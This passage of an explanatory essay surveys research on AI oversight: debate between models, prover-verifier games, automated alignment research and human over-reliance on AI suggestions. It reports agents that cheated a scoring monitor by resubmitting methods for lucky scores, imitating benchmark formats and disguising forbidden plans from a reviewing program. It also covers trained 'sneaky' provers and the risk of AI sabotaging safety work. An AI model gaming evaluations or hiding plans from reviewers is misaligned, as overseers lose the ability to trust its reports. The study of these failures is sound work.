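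This only works if the second debater knows which half is wrong. In a long verbal argument, the debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to say where the reasoning fails, and a dishonest opponent can choose an argument because it has this effect. Researchers call such an argument obfuscated. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes two theoretical responses. A 2023 protocol lets an honest debater win with modest computing power against an opponent with vastly more, and a 2025 protocol aims to make obfuscated arguments less effective. Experiments with real models have given mixed results.

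Elasky and colleagues tried a simpler version in May 2026. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles, all with answers that a program could check, so they could check the judge's verdicts. For comparison, they gave the judge only the proposer's defence of its solution.

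The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to the judge's handling of correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the improvement came from judges no longer approving wrong solutions. One of the judges that improved, Gemini 3 Flash, solved only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose solutions it judged, solved 62.5%.

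Debate helped in the pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the pairings where it failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges checked the solutions much less often once they had a critic. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit, so nearly all the gain came from a single independent critique. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that a second opinion can make a judge less careful.

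*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports experiments in which people judged debates on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The experiments included 507 people, about half of whom started with a false general belief about the topic.

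| What the human judges had | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One AI adviser arguing for an assigned answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, followed by a weighted vote of several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped, but more than four in ten individual judges were still wrong afterwards, on a question where guessing would be right half the time. Consulting a single adviser is closer to how most people use a chatbot. The adviser argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, and overall it left people no better informed. These averages don't show how many judges changed their minds in each direction.

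Debate did not consistently help AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. When panels of similar judges discussed a debate, judges in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. This happened even when the judges who were right had been more confident. The pattern reversed in panels of dissimilar judges.

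Training can make wrong answers more convincing. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models in the usual way, by rewarding answers that people were likely to approve, and gave people three to ten minutes to judge the results. The models got no better at the tasks, but people approved more of their wrong answers, by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 for programming problems. Any training that rewards approval also rewards mistakes that a judge overlooks, so the cause does not depend on the study's short time limits or its now-old models.

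### Training for answers that people can check

Another approach is to train a model to give answers that a weaker checker can follow. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes a game in which a small model, the verifier, learns to tell right solutions to school mathematics problems from wrong ones. Two provers earn rewards for solutions that the verifier accepts, a helpful one for correct solutions and a sneaky one for wrong solutions. The verifier then trains on the sneaky prover's solutions, and the game starts again.

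The experimenters also gave the helpful prover's solutions to human contractors to check under a strict time limit. As training went on, the prover solved more problems, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, the solutions were about as easy to check as those of the untrained model, and many more of them were correct. This is encouraging because the prover was trained only on what a small model could verify, not on what people find clear. However, the verifier has to learn from problems with known answers, such as these school problems.

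Training one model to be both correct and easy to check can make it less accurate, which researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a system in which one model solves the problem and another rewrites the solution for the checker. The system keeps its accuracy, and the solutions appear easier to check, but the experimenters had not yet measured this with people. The rewrite also has to be faithful to the original solution. Otherwise a checker could approve a clear argument that the solver never made, as can happen when a Lean proof departs from the paper.

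### Research with a score

AI alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, includes tasks with a clear test and tasks without one. In August 2026, Anthropic researchers published a study of each kind of task.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten failures to reduce in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could see each other's results.

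The researchers measured each failure with three to five benchmarks. A method's score on a benchmark was how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed, so raising a model from 50% to 80% scored 60%. The researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. Scores of 60%, 60% and 0% have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent could not win by ignoring a benchmark. The researchers hid the test questions from the agents, along with the existence of a further, held-out benchmark. They disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

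The best methods reduced all ten failures, and the improvement carried over to the held-out benchmarks and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method outperformed their ideas on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was unequal because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, which is more telling than the comparison with the researchers.

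A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a better score by chance, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewing program. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but they warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

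Anthropic writes that in this work "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix succeeds. But people chose and validated the benchmarks, and the agents had no target for failures that nobody had learned to measure. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) calls problems with such benchmarks "number-go-up tasks" and argues that people can delegate them even to AI systems they don't trust, because anyone can check the result. People would still have to decide which measures are worth improving.

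### Research without a score

Nobody can score a research proposal in this way before someone has carried it out, and often not even then. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) therefore compared AI models' judgments of proposals with those of experienced researchers. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety projects and asked the researchers to rate them. They used the ratings to build a test of 92 pairs, in which a model has to pick the proposal the researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

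Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is hard to distinguish from chance. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved six open problems in HorizonMath, scored near chance, as did Claude Opus 5. Skill at finding answers that a program can check did not seem to carry over to this task.

The human figure also needs care, because it depends on whether researchers had discussed the proposals and which judgements were counted. Before discussion, researchers agreed only about 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they had talked in pairs and when Baig and colleagues counted only strongly held judgements. It reached 77% when the test kept only pairs whose ratings were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The models had no discussion stage. In the comments on *TASTE*, a reader objected to the conclusion that models do worse than human researchers,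 and one author accepted that it would be fairer to say that they do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another reader calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

The study's labels record what researchers preferred, and no one yet knows which projects would have succeeded. The study is therefore weak evidence that human experts have much better judgement, and stronger evidence that no one has a reliable way to check this kind of work.

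Unlike a wrong matrix product, a bad proposal doesn't fail visibly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes three ways automated safety research could go wrong. The AI system could sabotage the work, or people and AI could fail to find a solution and know that they had failed. In the third case, which is the paper's subject, the research looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. A company would then be wrongly confident that its next model was safe. Human readers would not necessarily prevent this, because their approval makes the error look safe.

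### When people can stop checking each answer

Three conditions together make it reasonable to accept answers that no person has looked at:

- **An exact specification.** Someone has stated what counts as a correct answer, and the statement covers what users need.
- **A sound and independent checker.** It rejects wrong answers with a known, high probability, and the solver can neither influence it nor predict the parts of the test that have to stay secret.
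- **Reversible use.** If an answer turns out to be wrong, people can find out and undo the damage at an acceptable cost.

A matrix product that passes Freivalds' test meets the first two conditions, and whether it meets the third depends on how people use it. The automated researchers' methods came close to meeting all three while they stayed in the laboratory. If someone released a model trained with one of these methods, people would rely on it in situations the benchmarks did not cover, and the first and third conditions would no longer hold.

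A reliable checker, a clear specification and a reversible outcome can partly make up for one another. If the checker's chance of error is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the specification is beyond doubt, reversibility hardly matters. If an answer is easy to undo, a rough check may be enough. Human checking is hardest to give up when the specification is vague and the consequences are permanent, though people also have the least to check against in those cases.

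### An AI-designed drug

Drug discovery has long been partly automatic. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes Eve, a robot that his group built for early-stage drug discovery. It tested compounds, learned from the results and chose what to test next. Suppose a more modern system designs a molecule that is meant to block a protein involved in a disease. The conditions hold at some stages of its development and fail at others:

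| Stage | Exact specification? | Sound, independent check? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict on a computer whether it binds to the protein | yes | no, only a prediction | yes |
| Measure in the laboratory whether it binds | yes | largely | yes |
| Give it to a person for the first time | no | animal tests are only a partial guide | no |
| Approve it for general use | partly | trials can miss rare harm | only for future patients |

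A computer can score 100,000 molecules without a person approving each one first. Each score is only a prediction, but a wrong one does little harm because the best candidates are later tested in a laboratory. For most compounds, a robot can run that test without a person.

King points out that nature, unlike a human opponent, does not try to deceive a scientist. A search can still exploit flaws in the instrument. Many laboratory tests detect binding by a change in the light a sample gives off, and some compounds glow by themselves. A system that selects for bright samples will pick these compounds even if they don't bind, so chemists confirm promising compounds with a test that works in a different way. A second kernel with a different design guards against the same kind of error in proof checking.

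The claim also changes between stages. Li proposes that every result should state which stronger claim the evidence does not support. For a drug candidate, a successful laboratory test supports the claim that the compound works under the conditions of that test, but not the claim that it is a treatment. Since no laboratory instrument prevents the first claim from turning into the second, a person has to do it.

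More testing does not help as much as it does with matrices. Twenty rounds of Freivalds' test reduce the risk to one in a million because every wrong product fails at least half of the possible tests. Nothing guarantees that a harmful drug will hurt half of the people who take it. If it seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial in which 3,000 people take it has a 74% chance of seeing no case at all:

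(1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74.

People have to decide how much unseen risk is acceptable, for whom, and what to monitor after a drug is approved. A remedy for mild headaches and a drug for a fatal cancer can deserve different decisions even if their trial results are the same. An AI system could help with every part of this analysis, but the decision is about how to treat patients who may be harmed, which the measurements can't determine.

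### Does a human approver add anything?

Keeping a person in the process does not guarantee that anyone checks the answer. The legal and policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argued in 2022 that most people cannot provide the oversight required. He thought the requirement was worse than ineffective, because it makes a faulty system look acceptable and gives its owner someone else to blame.

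Medicine provides some of the clearest evidence of over-reliance. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms after seeing a suggestion they believed came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
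| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers read fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. These specialists were doing their normal work, with the evidence in front of them. Someone who approves an AI system's answer in an unfamiliar field is in a worse position. If the system is nearly always right, she also gets little practice at catching mistakes, and each check seems more like a waste of time.

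One reply is that people should check specifications and let machines check the outputs. As with formal statements, people can review a specification before the search starts, and that one review covers every answer. In the automated researchers' work, people could validate a few dozen benchmarks but could not have carefully examined all 1,601 training methods. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* raises the same problem for software, where models may soon write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to understand.

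This is good advice where an exact specification is possible. But people often learn what a specification left out only by looking at what a system did with it. Georgiev and colleagues found flaws in several of their evaluators by looking at the highest-scoring objects. So someone should still read a sample of the outputs, including the highest-scoring ones, to find gaps in the test. This is more useful than approving each answer and takes far less time.

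For work like the safety proposals, there is no adequate specification to review, so someone has to judge the output itself. An organisation can at least test how well its reviewers do this. Airport security services insert images of weapons into the X-rays of real luggage and record how often screeners notice them. A laboratory could similarly give its reviewers some proposals with a known, serious flaw. If reviewers approve most of the flawed proposals, their approval of other proposals provides little assurance, and the laboratory needs to give them more time, an independent critic or fewer proposals to review.
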